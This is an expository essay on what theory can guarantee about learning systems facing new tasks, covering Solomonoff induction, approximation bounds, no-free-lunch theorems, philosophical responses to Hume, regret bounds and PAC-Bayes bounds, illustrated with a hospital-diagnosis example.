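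The assumption is safest when someone controls what the tasks are made of. A programmer who wrote all ten options for each step knows there are no others, so they can rely on the guarantee even for programs that no one has run before. A doctor facing an unknown disease has no complete list of the markers it might act through. Biochemistry may make it plausible that the markers are familiar ones, but the doctor cannot confirm this from the hundred hospitals' records.

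## Training on every computable task

The guarantees for shared structure fail if the new task contains a part that was missing from the training tasks. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is meant to avoid this by including every task that a computer program could generate. Each of these tasks has a positive probability, so no computable task is outside the environment.

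### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting a sequence one symbol at a time. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that we can rephrase classification and other learning problems as sequence prediction. For example, to predict diagnoses at a hospital, we write each patient's test results followed by the diagnosis, one patient after another. The system then predicts each diagnosis from everything before it in the sequence. A task μ is a process that generates such a sequence, possibly with some randomness.

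To assign the probabilities, we fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task μ on this machine. The task gets a weight w of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit in that program halves the weight. These weights arise if we choose each bit of a program by flipping a coin, because a particular K-bit program then comes up with probability 2^(−K).

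The predictor ξ is the weighted mixture of all these tasks. If ν(x) is the probability that task ν produces a sequence starting with x, then

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all computable tasks. To predict the next symbol, we divide the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the sequence so far. Tasks that gave high probability to the symbols already seen therefore count for more in the next prediction.

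Suppose the sequence consists of bits and follows a fixed rule with K = 100. The mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), since the true rule alone contributes that much. Each time the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most 100 times, because that probability never falls below 2^(−100).

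A similar argument covers tasks with randomness. At each step, we take the difference between the true probability of each symbol and the mixture's probability, square it, and add up the squares. The expected total over the whole sequence, S(μ, ξ), satisfies

S(μ, ξ) ≤ ln 2 · log₂(1/w) ≤ K ln 2.

For K = 1,000, the total is at most 693, even if the sequence never ends. This bound grows only logarithmically as a task becomes rarer, while the limit ε/p grows in proportion to 1/p. The mixture does much better because it keeps learning from the new task's data.

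### What the bound leaves open

Worlds A and B, which differ only in the labels of the new disease, are both computable if the labelling rule is. The program for B is only a few bits longer than the program for A, because it also has to swap the labels. The bound is therefore nearly the same in both worlds, although any predictor must do badly in at least one of them before it receives a label. The bound allows this because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. The squared error on one binary prediction can be as large as 2, so a total of 693 allows 346 confident and completely wrong diagnoses in a row.

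We could also join the records of all hundred hospitals and the new one into a single sequence. If a computable process generated the whole sequence, the bound covers the new hospital without a task-IID assumption, even if its rules differ from the others'. But all the error the bound allows could come right after the rules change, even if the mixture predicted the first hundred hospitals well.

The choice of machine matters too. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which can be large and depends on the two machines but not on the task. On a machine that swaps labels by default, world B has the shorter program, so the mixture would favour it. Choosing a machine therefore means assuming that some new tasks are more likely than others, and the training data cannot confirm this assumption when both worlds fit the data equally well.

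One might add a level and infer the universal machine from the data. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a hyperprior over all universal machines and proves that the resulting predictors are exactly the ones Solomonoff induction already allows. In this sense the regress of levels ends, although one must still choose the hyperprior. Young also proves that the predictor's expected excess loss on a new sequence goes to zero as the data set grows. This result assumes that the old and new sequences come from the same source, as the task-IID assumption does for tasks.

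The most serious difficulty is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will run forever without producing another symbol. No computable predictor can match its guarantee either. For any computable predictor, we can write a short program that runs it and always outputs the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. The predictor then has a squared error of at least 1/2 at every step, so its total error on this computable sequence is infinite.

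We can get a weaker guarantee by limiting the class of tasks. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, points out that a mixture over a restricted class, such as all programs that finish within a certain time, has the same kind of bound for every task in that class. The bound doesn't cover the contrarian program, which has to run the whole mixture and so needs more time than the class allows.

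### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They repeatedly generated a random program, ran it, and trained a network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The training loss was the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that occurred. The predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is the weighted mixture of the programs, so a network with enough capacity and data would approach it if training succeeded.

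Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs in a minimal language with seven instructions. To keep the computation finite, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and limited its output to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences.

Larger networks predicted better. Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact Solomonoff predictor to compare them with, so they calculated an upper limit on its loss from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, so we can't tell from this result how close the networks came to the Solomonoff predictor. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

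A second experiment used a narrower class of tasks for which the ideal predictor is computable. In these tasks, the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched the ideal predictor on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, although the exact method works at any length. In a later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that a network's behaviour outside its training distribution depends on its architecture and not on the Bayesian theory.

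Most random programs produce dull output. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, we can sample some programs more often than others and the mixture stays universal, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. Changing the sampling this way gave them 137 times as many interesting programs. One could also favour programs that resemble human tasks, since a universal machine doesn't necessarily favour them.

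Bloem tested a related method on real data. He passed random noise through randomly initialised neural networks, sometimes several times, and trained transformers on the output. Without training on text or code, the transformers predicted Wikipedia articles and program code better than a simple statistical model fitted to the same context. However, they did not learn to predict strings in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, which a truly universal predictor should do easily.

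Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, show how rarely random sampling finds useful structure. They searched the output of 164 million random programs for arithmetic, geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci sequences, and found only arithmetic ones. If one random program in 55 million produced a Fibonacci sequence, a sample of this size would contain one with a probability of about 95%. Fibonacci sequences therefore probably have a total weight below 2^(−25), even though their rule is simple to state.

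Cowsik and colleagues then trained a second network to propose programs the first could learn the most from. The second network found all five families by round 512 of training. The predictors trained with it improved much faster on real text, images and audio than those trained on random programs, and they learned several new tasks from examples in their input. The predictors trained on a fixed universal distribution showed little sign of learning this way. Giving every program a positive probability was not enough to produce a good predictor in practice.

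### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much of the ideal guarantee remains when training is slightly imperfect. Let ρ be the trained predictor, and suppose that its expected log-loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above that of the mixture ξ. This is the same as saying that the KL divergence of ρ from ξ is at most η. For every task μ with weight w,

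S(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.10 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The first term is essentially the ideal predictor's bound. The second comes from the approximation and can be enormous because it grows with 1/w rather than log(1/w). With w = 2^(−K) and η = 0.01, the second term is about 10 for K = 10 and about 10 million for K = 30.

An η of 0.01 would be an excellent result. Genewein and colleagues report that networks came about this close to the ideal predictor, in total over 256 predictions, on sequences of coin flips whose bias changes from time to time. Even then, the guarantee is vacuous once K reaches 16, because the bound is then above 512, and the total squared error over 256 predictions can never exceed 512. With seven equally likely instructions, a particular sequence of six has a probability of about 2^(−17).

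The true error could be much smaller than the bound, of course. But Li and Teng prove that, up to a constant factor, no better bound can follow from η alone. Their proof constructs a predictor that has almost the ideal average loss and fails badly on one task:

1. Choose a task that always produces the same sequence of bits, and an opening section of this sequence, or prefix, that has a small probability q under the mixture.
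2. Let ρ make the same predictions as ξ until it has seen this prefix.
3. For the next N bits of the chosen sequence, let ρ give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. If the sequence departs from the chosen one, ρ goes back to copying ξ.

Each changed prediction occurs with probability at most q and adds at most one bit to the loss when it does. The expected log-loss therefore rises by at most qN, which is at most η if N is at most η/q. But on the chosen task the prefix always appears, and each of the N coin-flip predictions has a squared error of 1/2. With N close to η/q, the total extra error is about η/(2q).

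If q = 2^(−30) and η = 0.01, ρ can guess at random for about 10.7 million predictions, which adds about 5.4 million to the squared error. An engineer who looked only at the average loss would see it rise by at most 0.01 bits.

The extra error is of order η/w only if the prefix is about as rare as the task itself. Li and Teng use prefixes made of m ones, a zero, and then m bits with no shorter description. The ones and the zero show where the prefix ends, so no prefix is the beginning of another. After the prefix, the task produces only zeros. The mixture gives such a prefix a probability of order 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the whole task, and infinitely many such tasks exist.

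In the hospital example, the prefix could be an unusual code at the top of one hospital's records. The system would guess at random in that hospital and work normally everywhere else. The theorem shows that a good average log-loss cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one. The construction uses the whole allowance η on a single task. If it divided the allowance evenly among 1,000 equally rare tasks, each would get an extra error of about 5,400.

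Genewein and colleagues argue that training large language models on vast and varied text can be seen as approximating a universal predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction does not show that a model weights programs by their length. Li and Teng's construction supports this objection, because ρ has nearly the same loss as the mixture but does not update as the mixture would on the chosen task.

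### Average error and shifts between tasks

If we average over tasks in proportion to their weights, the expected extra error is much smaller, at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for η = 0.01. Li and Teng prove this by showing that the average squared error of any predictor equals the mixture's average error plus the squared difference between that predictor and the mixture. The failure on the rare task is consistent with this bound because an extra error of 5.4 million, multiplied by a probability of 2^(−30), adds only 0.005 to the average.

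Between these two cases is a shift that makes some tasks more common than they were in training. Suppose no task becomes more than C times as likely. Compared with the ideal predictor for the new mix of tasks, the average extra error of ρ is then at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²,

which is of order log C + Cη. The table gives this limit for η = 0.01.

| Largest increase in a task's probability, C | Limit on the average extra error |
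|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | about 7,600 |
| 2³⁰ (all use is on one task with weight 2^(−30)) | about 7.5 million |

The 10% bound from robust meta-learning has a similar condition, with C = 10. Here every computable task has some positive weight w, so C is finite when all use is on a single task. It then equals 1/w, which is extremely large for a task with a long program.

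The formula also shows how much the choice of machine can matter. If two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, switching between them can change a task's probability by a factor of up to 4^c. With c = 10, the bound's main term, 4^c η, is about 10,000. For the ideal predictor, the same switch adds only about 10 bits to a task's program.

Engineers can reduce the problem for tasks they know about in advance. If they reserve a share λ of the training data for an important family of tasks, the extra error on that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. If λ and η are both 0.01, the terms are about 6.6 and 1. Engineers could also divide the tasks into categories and train the network to do well on the worst category. But both methods require someone to list the families or categories first, which is hard for an unprecedented task.

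Li and Teng also propose a training loss that requires no such list. It raises the log-loss of each sequence to a power p of at least 2 before averaging, so large failures count for more. The approximation term then grows as (η/w)^(1/p), where η is now the excess in this loss. With p = 2, η = 0.01 and K = 30, the term falls from 10.7 million to about 3,300, which is still far above what the ideal predictor needs.

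### Whether we can know η

To use any of these bounds, we have to know η, the difference between the trained network's log-loss and the mixture's, which is the lowest possible. We can estimate the network's log-loss on fresh samples from the training distribution, but for random programs, we would have to compute the mixture to find the lowest loss. This is impossible for the full universal mixture and impractical for the limited version that Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

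For unlimited sequences from the full mixture, η is infinite for every computable predictor. If η were finite, Li and Teng's bound would give a finite total error on every computable task, including the contrarian program, where the total error is infinite. The bounds can apply to a real network only if we fix the sequence length or restrict the class of programs.

A network trained on limited data might give zero probability to something that never occurred in its training sample but can occur in use, and a single such event makes the log-loss infinite. Li and Teng therefore prove a version of the average-case bound that measures the distance from the mixture in squared error. This version has an extra term for limited data, and that term shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

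But the rate in the proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences of 256 bits. If all of them can occur, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−256), and the proof needs on the order of 2⁵¹² training sequences before the term starts to shrink. It shows that enough data would suffice, but it gives no useful figure for any data set we could collect.

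### Synthetic tables and real ones

Prior-data fitted networks use the same idea for a more limited purpose. Engineers write a program that generates synthetic data sets, and they train a transformer to predict the missing labels in each one. When given a real data set, the trained transformer learns in context from the labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. The generator is a prior that is easy to sample from but hard to use directly for Bayesian calculations.

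TabPFN, a well-known network of this type, makes predictions for small tables, such as a hospital's records of a few hundred patients. Bloem calls the approach's performance on tables remarkably strong. TabPFN is trained on synthetic data from a prior carefully designed for tables, not from random programs, and many researchers think such networks need a prior that overlaps with the real data. Its success is therefore evidence that its designers chose a prior that suits many real tables, but it doesn't show that the network would do well on a very different kind of table.

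The theory for mixtures also applies here if we treat each kind of synthetic table as a task with its own weight. Suppose the generator only produces tables in which the diagnosis depends on at most five columns, but the real hospital's diagnosis depends on twelve. The real task has zero weight, so neither bound covers it. More rows would not solve this, because even the ideal predictor for the synthetic tables can only approach the closest five-column rule, just as the Bayes-optimal predictor, on tasks outside its cap, could only approach the closest vector inside.

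We could try to protect the network by making 1% of its training tables the output of random programs. A rule with K = 30 would then have a weight of at least 2^(−30)/100. The ideal predictor's total squared error on it would be at most about 25, so a few hundred patients might well be enough to learn the rule. But for a trained network with η = 0.01, the approximation term alone is about a billion. A total squared error that large is impossible on a table of a few hundred rows, so we can't use the bound to tell how well the network would do there.

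## Guarantees without any distribution over tasks

The guarantees described so far all assume something about which tasks can arise or how new tasks relate to old ones. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether we can justify such assumptions. Learning theorists have proved guarantees that hold for any sequence of tasks, but these only cover the learner's performance relative to a fixed set of alternatives.

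### Hume's problem and the levels of induction

In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies an inference from cases we have observed to cases we haven't. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out Hume's argument against any justification of this principle as a dilemma:

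- We could try to prove the principle by reasoning alone. But Hume held that such proofs only establish claims that we can't deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature.
- We could argue from experience that the principle has held so far. But to conclude that it will go on holding, we would need the principle itself, which makes the argument circular.

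The two-world proof is a mathematical version of the first half. World B, where the signs of the new disease point the wrong way, is not contradictory, so neither logic nor the training data can rule it out. The second half applies to an engineer who trusts the system with a new disease because it succeeded at a hundred hospitals.

*Choice and Chance* (Skyrms, 1966) discusses an attempt to escape the circle by separating levels of induction. A level-1 rule predicts events, such as the next patient's diagnosis. A level-2 rule predicts whether level-1 arguments will succeed. If most of them have succeeded so far, it predicts that the next one will too, which supports the level-1 rule. A level-3 rule supports the level-2 rule in the same way. No rule supports itself, but each depends on a rule at the level above, so the levels never end.

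But a counterinductivist, who expects patterns to break, can build the same structure. Their level-1 rule has mostly failed, but under their level-2 rule past failure is a sign of future success, so the level-2 rule supports the level-1 rule. The same holds at every level, so we can't use support from the next level up to decide which of the two systems to trust.

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton calls the regress of rules fanciful because even its first one or two steps are strained. He holds that particular facts, not universal rules, warrant inductive inferences. On this view, a manufacturer's laboratory tests could warrant the inference that a new blood analyser will read within 0.01 of the old one. Those tests rest on further facts, which form a tangled network across the sciences rather than a ladder of ever more general rules. Norton's view seems to describe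 well how doctors would dismiss world B, but it helps least with an unprecedented task, because that is where we know the fewest relevant facts.

Skyrms's levels resemble the hierarchy of tasks, environments and distributions over environments. In both, a claim about one level depends on the level above, and adding a level moves the unsupported assumption up without removing it.

However, the IID assumption breaks the tie between induction and counterinduction, which nothing in Skyrms's levels does. If the hundred hospitals and the next one are independent draws from τ, a method's average error at the hundred is probably close to its expected error at the next. One can then prove that the method with the much better record is probably the better choice, so the counterinductivist is wrong.

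Skyrms's levels also show which rule supports which, but not how much evidence there is. In the hierarchy of environments, we can measure the evidence by counting the independent draws at each level.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, express Hume's doubt mathematically. In a simple version, each input in a finite set X has a correct label of 0 or 1, and the learner sees some of the labels and predicts the rest. If the correct labelling is drawn uniformly from all 2^|X| labellings, then for every learning algorithm, the expected share of wrong predictions on the unseen inputs is exactly 1/2.

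*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a case with three yes-or-no features of a bowl of oatmeal. The features could equally be three medical tests, each positive (1) or negative (0). There are eight kinds of patient and 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Suppose the training data cover six kinds, all healthy, and leave out 110 and 111, the patients who are positive on the first two tests. Four labellings fit the data. The table gives the error of three learners on the two unseen kinds.

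| Correct diagnoses for 110 and 111 | Predicts healthy, healthy | Predicts ill, ill | Predicts healthy, ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy, healthy | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| healthy, ill | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ill, healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| ill, ill | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first learner extends the pattern in the data and the second reverses it, yet both have an average of 1/2. The calculation is the same for each of the 64 ways to label the six training kinds, so the average over all 256 labellings is also 1/2.

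The two-world proof only gave a lower limit on the error in the worse of two worlds. The new result concerns the average over all worlds, and it depends on the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we have no reason to accept that distribution. It makes every label an independent coin flip, so the labels we have seen give no information about the others, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no learner working from data alone can succeed in every situation. Every such learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of extending the data over others.

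The theorem doesn't contradict the single-task bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error. If diagnoses were coin flips and there were very many kinds of patient, a predictor close to the prior would probably have a training error near 1/2, and the bound on its true error would be no lower. The true error in the single-task bounds also includes error on kinds of patient seen in training. In the example, if all eight kinds are equally common, a learner that remembers the six it has seen has an average error of 1/8.

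### Choosing a method by its track record

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers a proposal much like meta-learning, in which we run several methods on many real problems, record the results, and learn from them which method to use next. Wolpert objects that this only gives us another learning problem, to which the theorems apply again.

His main example is cross-validation, which tests each candidate method on data held back from its training and picks the one with the lowest error. One scientist uses cross-validation, and another picks the method with the highest error from the same candidates. Since the candidates are fixed, each scientist's whole procedure turns data into predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm. By the theorem, both procedures have the same average error on unseen inputs. The second scientist wins on as many problems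 as the first, if we weight each problem by the size of the win.

Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over problems only as a tool, and doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely. But he points out that we must show that the real distribution favours our method, not just that it differs from the uniform one. He proves a related theorem for search algorithms, which look for the best input to an unknown function. A search algorithm that does better than another under some distributions over problems must do correspondingly worse under the rest. A distribution over problems plays the same role as a task environment, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to environments as well as to tasks. Wolpert accepts that almost every scientist would still choose cross-validation, but he says that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify the choice.

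### Simple problems and explicit models

One reply is that real problems are much simpler than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data sets tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased toward simplicity too. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. Wilson similarly argued in 2025 in favor of very flexible models with a mild bias toward simple solutions.

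The uniform distribution gives simple problems almost no weight. With 20 yes-or-no tests, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of patient, and about 2^(1,000,000) ways to label them. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these labellings have a program shorter than 1,000 bits. If most real problems have such programs, we can learn very little about them from the average over all labellings.

Wolpert objects that an earlier argument of this type merely assumes a particular prior. It does, but the assumption may be a good one, and the success of general-purpose methods on many different problems is evidence for it. The assumption helps less with a new disease. In the three-test example, "everyone is healthy" is the simplest rule that fits the data, but "ill if the first two tests are both positive" is also short, fits the same data, and gives the opposite diagnosis for both unseen kinds. Worlds A and B likewise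 differ by only a few bits.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald have a different reply, which makes no claim about what real problems are like. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is an explicit set of predictors to choose from. One such algorithm picks the predictor in the model with the lowest training error. For N predictors and m IID examples, a standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true error exceeds that of the best predictor in the model by at most

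2√(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)).

With eight predictors, 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.11. The result holds for every distribution D and every model with eight predictors. An algorithm that picks the predictor with the highest training error has no such guarantee, so we have a reason to prefer the first algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against its opposite in the same way, relative to the candidates it chooses from.

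The guarantee is relative to the eight predictors in the model, so if the best of them is wrong for 45% of patients, the algorithm's choice could be wrong for 56%. It still requires the new patient to come from D. Applied to meta-learning, the argument justifies Baxter's learner relative to its family of hypothesis spaces, but only for new tasks from τ.

### Regret

Regret bounds still compare the learner with a fixed set of alternatives, but they assume no distribution over tasks. Suppose a learner meets n tasks in sequence and has N strategies, such as ten diagnostic systems with different training. Each strategy has a loss between 0 and 1 on each task. The learner picks a strategy, incurs its loss, and then finds out how well every strategy would have done. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that did best over the whole sequence.

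The learner can't just copy whichever strategy has done best so far. Suppose there are two strategies, and on every task the one the learner copies has a loss of 1 while the other has a loss of 0. After 100 tasks the learner has a loss of 100. The two strategies have a loss of 100 between them, so the better one has at most 50, and the regret is at least 50. A sequence like this can be constructed against any rule that makes predictable choices.

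A standard solution uses weights and chance:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. For each task, pick a strategy at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the task, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η > 0 sets how fast the learner reacts.

To bound the regret, we follow the total weight, which starts at N. By Hoeffding's lemma, each task changes its logarithm by at most −η times the learner's expected loss plus η²/8. At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best strategy, e^(−ηL), where L is that strategy's total loss. Combining the two facts gives an expected regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηn/8. The best choice of η makes this

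√(n ln N / 2).

With ten strategies and 100 hospitals, the total regret is at most 10.7, or 0.107 per hospital. With 10,000 hospitals, this limit falls to 0.011 per hospital. Increasing the number of strategies from ten to 1,000 raises the limit for 100 hospitals only to 0.19 per hospital.

The proof doesn't depend on where the tasks come from. It still holds if an opponent chooses each hospital after studying the learner's weights, as long as the opponent doesn't know the next random pick. We can check the remaining conditions before deployment, because they concern the strategies, the range of the loss and the feedback after each task.

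The feedback condition can still be a serious restriction. Once we know the correct diagnoses, we can work out how all ten systems would have done. But if the systems choose treatments, we only see the effect of the treatment the patient received. A standard bound for that case is √(2nN ln N), which averages 0.68 per task for N = 10 strategies and n = 100 tasks.

### Learning across tasks without an environment

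Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016), in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, use the same weights for a learner that improves from one task to the next. The learner chooses among K representations, which are ways of turning raw inputs into features. For each hospital, it picks one at random according to the weights, then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to make predictions for one patient after another. After the last patient, it lowers the weights of the representations that did badly at that hospital.

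For T tasks with m examples each and losses between 0 and C, the learner's expected average loss is at most

min over k of [B(k) + β(k, m)] + C√(ln K / (2T)).

B(k) is the average loss of a competitor that uses representation k throughout and is given in advance the best predictor to combine with it at each hospital. The term β(k, m) is the extra loss from having to learn that predictor from the hospital's own patients. With 20 representations, 100 hospitals and C = 1, the last term is 0.12. If each representation allows 1,000 predictors and each hospital has 1,000 patients, β is about 0.06 under a standard bound. The learner's average loss is then at most about 0.18 above that of the best such competitor.

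For some losses, including squared error, β falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. Sharing a representation can therefore help even when each hospital has few patients. But the representation must suit the whole sequence. If none of the 20 representations works for the new disease, B(k) includes that failure for every k, and the bound allows the learner to fail too.

The bound also concerns the average loss over the tasks in the sequence, not the expected error on one further task. To bound that expected error, Alquier and colleagues use Baxter's setting, which brings back the task-IID assumption.

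### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to answer Hume's problem of induction. Henderson (2023) explains in *Crossing Levels* that Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which predicts by combining other methods according to their past success. Schurz's preferred meta-inductive strategy takes a weighted average of the available predictions, with more weight on methods that have done better than the strategy itself. Its success rate converges to that of the best accessible method, whatever the sequence of events.

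Schurz concludes that we are justified in using this strategy because it is optimal, even though we can't show that it is reliable. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who compared induction to operating on a gravely ill patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will work, but knows that nothing else could. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, describes the shared position as the view that no method is guaranteed or even likely to work, but that meta-level induction will work if anything does.

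This result is compatible with Wolpert's. Suppose 100 events are all fair coin flips and ten methods guess independently at random. Each method makes 50 errors on average, and so does the meta-inductivist, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. By luck, the best of the ten will make only about 42. The meta-inductivist's regret is then about 8, within the limit of 10.7. Wolpert's result concerns average error over all sequences, whereas Schurz needs only a limit on how many more errors the meta-inductivist makes than the best method in any one sequence.

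Schurz also wants to justify ordinary induction. Inductive methods have been more successful than others so far, so he argues that meta-induction justifies us in favouring them in future. Henderson rejects this step. The proof of optimality covers only the meta-inductivist, who would shift weight to other methods if inductive ones began to fail, whereas a person committed to induction would not.

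Tom Sterkenburg defended a more modest conclusion. If induction has been so successful that it holds nearly all the weight in meta-induction, the two strategies make almost the same next prediction, so we are justified in following induction for now. Henderson rejects this too, because a coin flip can happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning without justifying reliance on the coin. We would need a reason to expect the agreement, and she argues that induction's success, if it continues, comes from how the world is structured and not from induction's resemblance to meta-induction.

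Whichever of them is right about justification, the regret bound doesn't limit the error of the favourite's next prediction. A diagnostic system that holds 99% of the weight after a hundred hospitals has an excellent record, but its error at the next one could still be large.

### When the competitors fail

A regret bound becomes an absolute guarantee only if we know that some competitor will do well. If the best of ten strategies has an average loss of at most 0.05 over 100 hospitals, the learner's expected average loss is at most 0.16. But those hospitals include ones still to come, so the 0.05 bound is an assumption about new tasks that the strategies' past results can't prove.

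We might try to make sure that some competitor always does well by pairing every system that predicts h(x) with one that predicts 1 − h(x). One of the two must then succeed in world A and the other in world B. But the learner still has to choose between them before it sees a label, and its record can lead it to choose badly.

Suppose h has an error of 0.05 at the first hundred hospitals, so its opposite has an error of 0.95. The next hundred treat only the new disease, where every sign is reversed, so the two errors swap. By then the learner has put nearly all its weight on h, and it needs almost another hundred hospitals to recover. Its average error over the second hundred is about 0.91. But its total loss over all 200 hospitals is about 100.5, and each competitor's is exactly 100, so its regret is about 0.5.

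We can improve on this by adding competitors that switch once, either from h to its opposite or from its opposite to h. With the two that never switch, this makes 400 competitors over 200 hospitals. The one that switches at the right moment has a total loss of 10, and the regret bound is 24.5, so the learner's expected loss is at most 34.5 instead of about 100. The learner can now adapt to the new disease much faster, but the bound still doesn't limit the loss at the first hospital that treats that disease.

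### Failures that cannot be undone

Even when one strategy does well on every task, a limit on average regret allows the learner to do very badly on some of them. The limit of 0.107 for 100 hospitals allows ten complete failures. For 10,000 hospitals, the limit on the average is ten times smaller but allows 107 complete failures. If one of ten strategies never fails, a sharper bound limits the learner's total expected loss to ln 10, or about 2.3, which still allows the learner to fail completely on a task where the best strategy succeeds.

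Giving disasters a higher loss doesn't reduce the number of disasters the regret bound allows. If one disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary failures, we set C to 1,000 and measure losses in ordinary failures. The bound is proportional to C, so the total regret it allows rises from 10.7 to about 10,700, which is still enough for ten disasters.

Irreversible failures cause a further problem, because regret compares strategies on the same sequence of tasks. Suppose a health service must choose between two systems for its first hospital. One would cause a scandal that makes patients refuse all later treatment, giving a loss of 1 on each of the next 99 tasks. The other would lead to no losses. Two possible worlds differ only in which system is dangerous, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Any learner has at least a 50% chance of choosing the dangerous system in one of these worlds, so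 its expected loss there is at least 49.5.

Standard regret includes almost none of this loss. In the sequence that actually occurred, every strategy would have a loss of 1 on each task after the scandal. The learner's regret is therefore at most 1, from the first hospital, even though the other choice would have avoided 99 losses.

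## Evidence gathered on the new task itself

A health service can avoid some losses of this kind by trying a system on a few cases of the new task before relying on it. The two-world proof limits only what a learner can achieve before it sees a label from the new task. Once it has labels, some guarantees apply even if the task had probability zero in training.

### The single-task bound on a novel task

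The single-task PAC-Bayes bound is valid even at a hospital that treats only the new disease, because the prior learned at our hundred hospitals was fixed without that hospital's records. The size of the bound depends on how well the prior suits the disease.

The version in Pentina and Lampert's 2015 paper limits the gap between true error and training error to about (KL + 3.1)/√m at δ = 0.05, where KL is the divergence and m is the number of labelled records. If the new hospital has 10,000 records and the divergence is 5, the limit is 0.08, as before. If the disease is so unlike the earlier ones that the divergence is 200, the limit is 2.03, which is vacuous. A million records would reduce it to 0.20.

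These divergences are easier to picture if the learner picks a single predictor from a list. The divergence is then ln(1/q), where q is the probability the prior gave that predictor. A divergence of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 150, and a divergence of 200 to about 1 in 10⁸⁷. The bound can still be informative when q is this small because it depends on the logarithm of q.

Whether 10,000 records are too few also depends on which bound we use. Pentina and Lampert's 2014 paper restates an older one by David McAllester, in which the gap is at most

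√[(KL + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2)/(2m − 1)].

The table compares the two at δ = 0.05.

| Labelled records | Divergence from the prior | Limit on the gap, 2015 form | Limit on the gap, square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 200 | 20 (vacuous) | 1.03 (vacuous) |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.03 (vacuous) | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

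A good prior therefore reduces the amount of data needed. The hospital needs about 840 records to bring the square-root limit down to 0.1 when the divergence is 5, and about 10,700 when the divergence is 200.

On a novel task, the hospital can no longer be assured in advance that the bound will be small, because nobody knows the divergence until the system has trained on the new disease. Suppose the prior favours predictors that suit world A and the hospital turns out to be in world B. The system will then have a high training error if it stays close to its prior, or a high divergence if it moves away to fit the records. The bound is valid in both cases, and the staff can see from its value that the prior has not helped.

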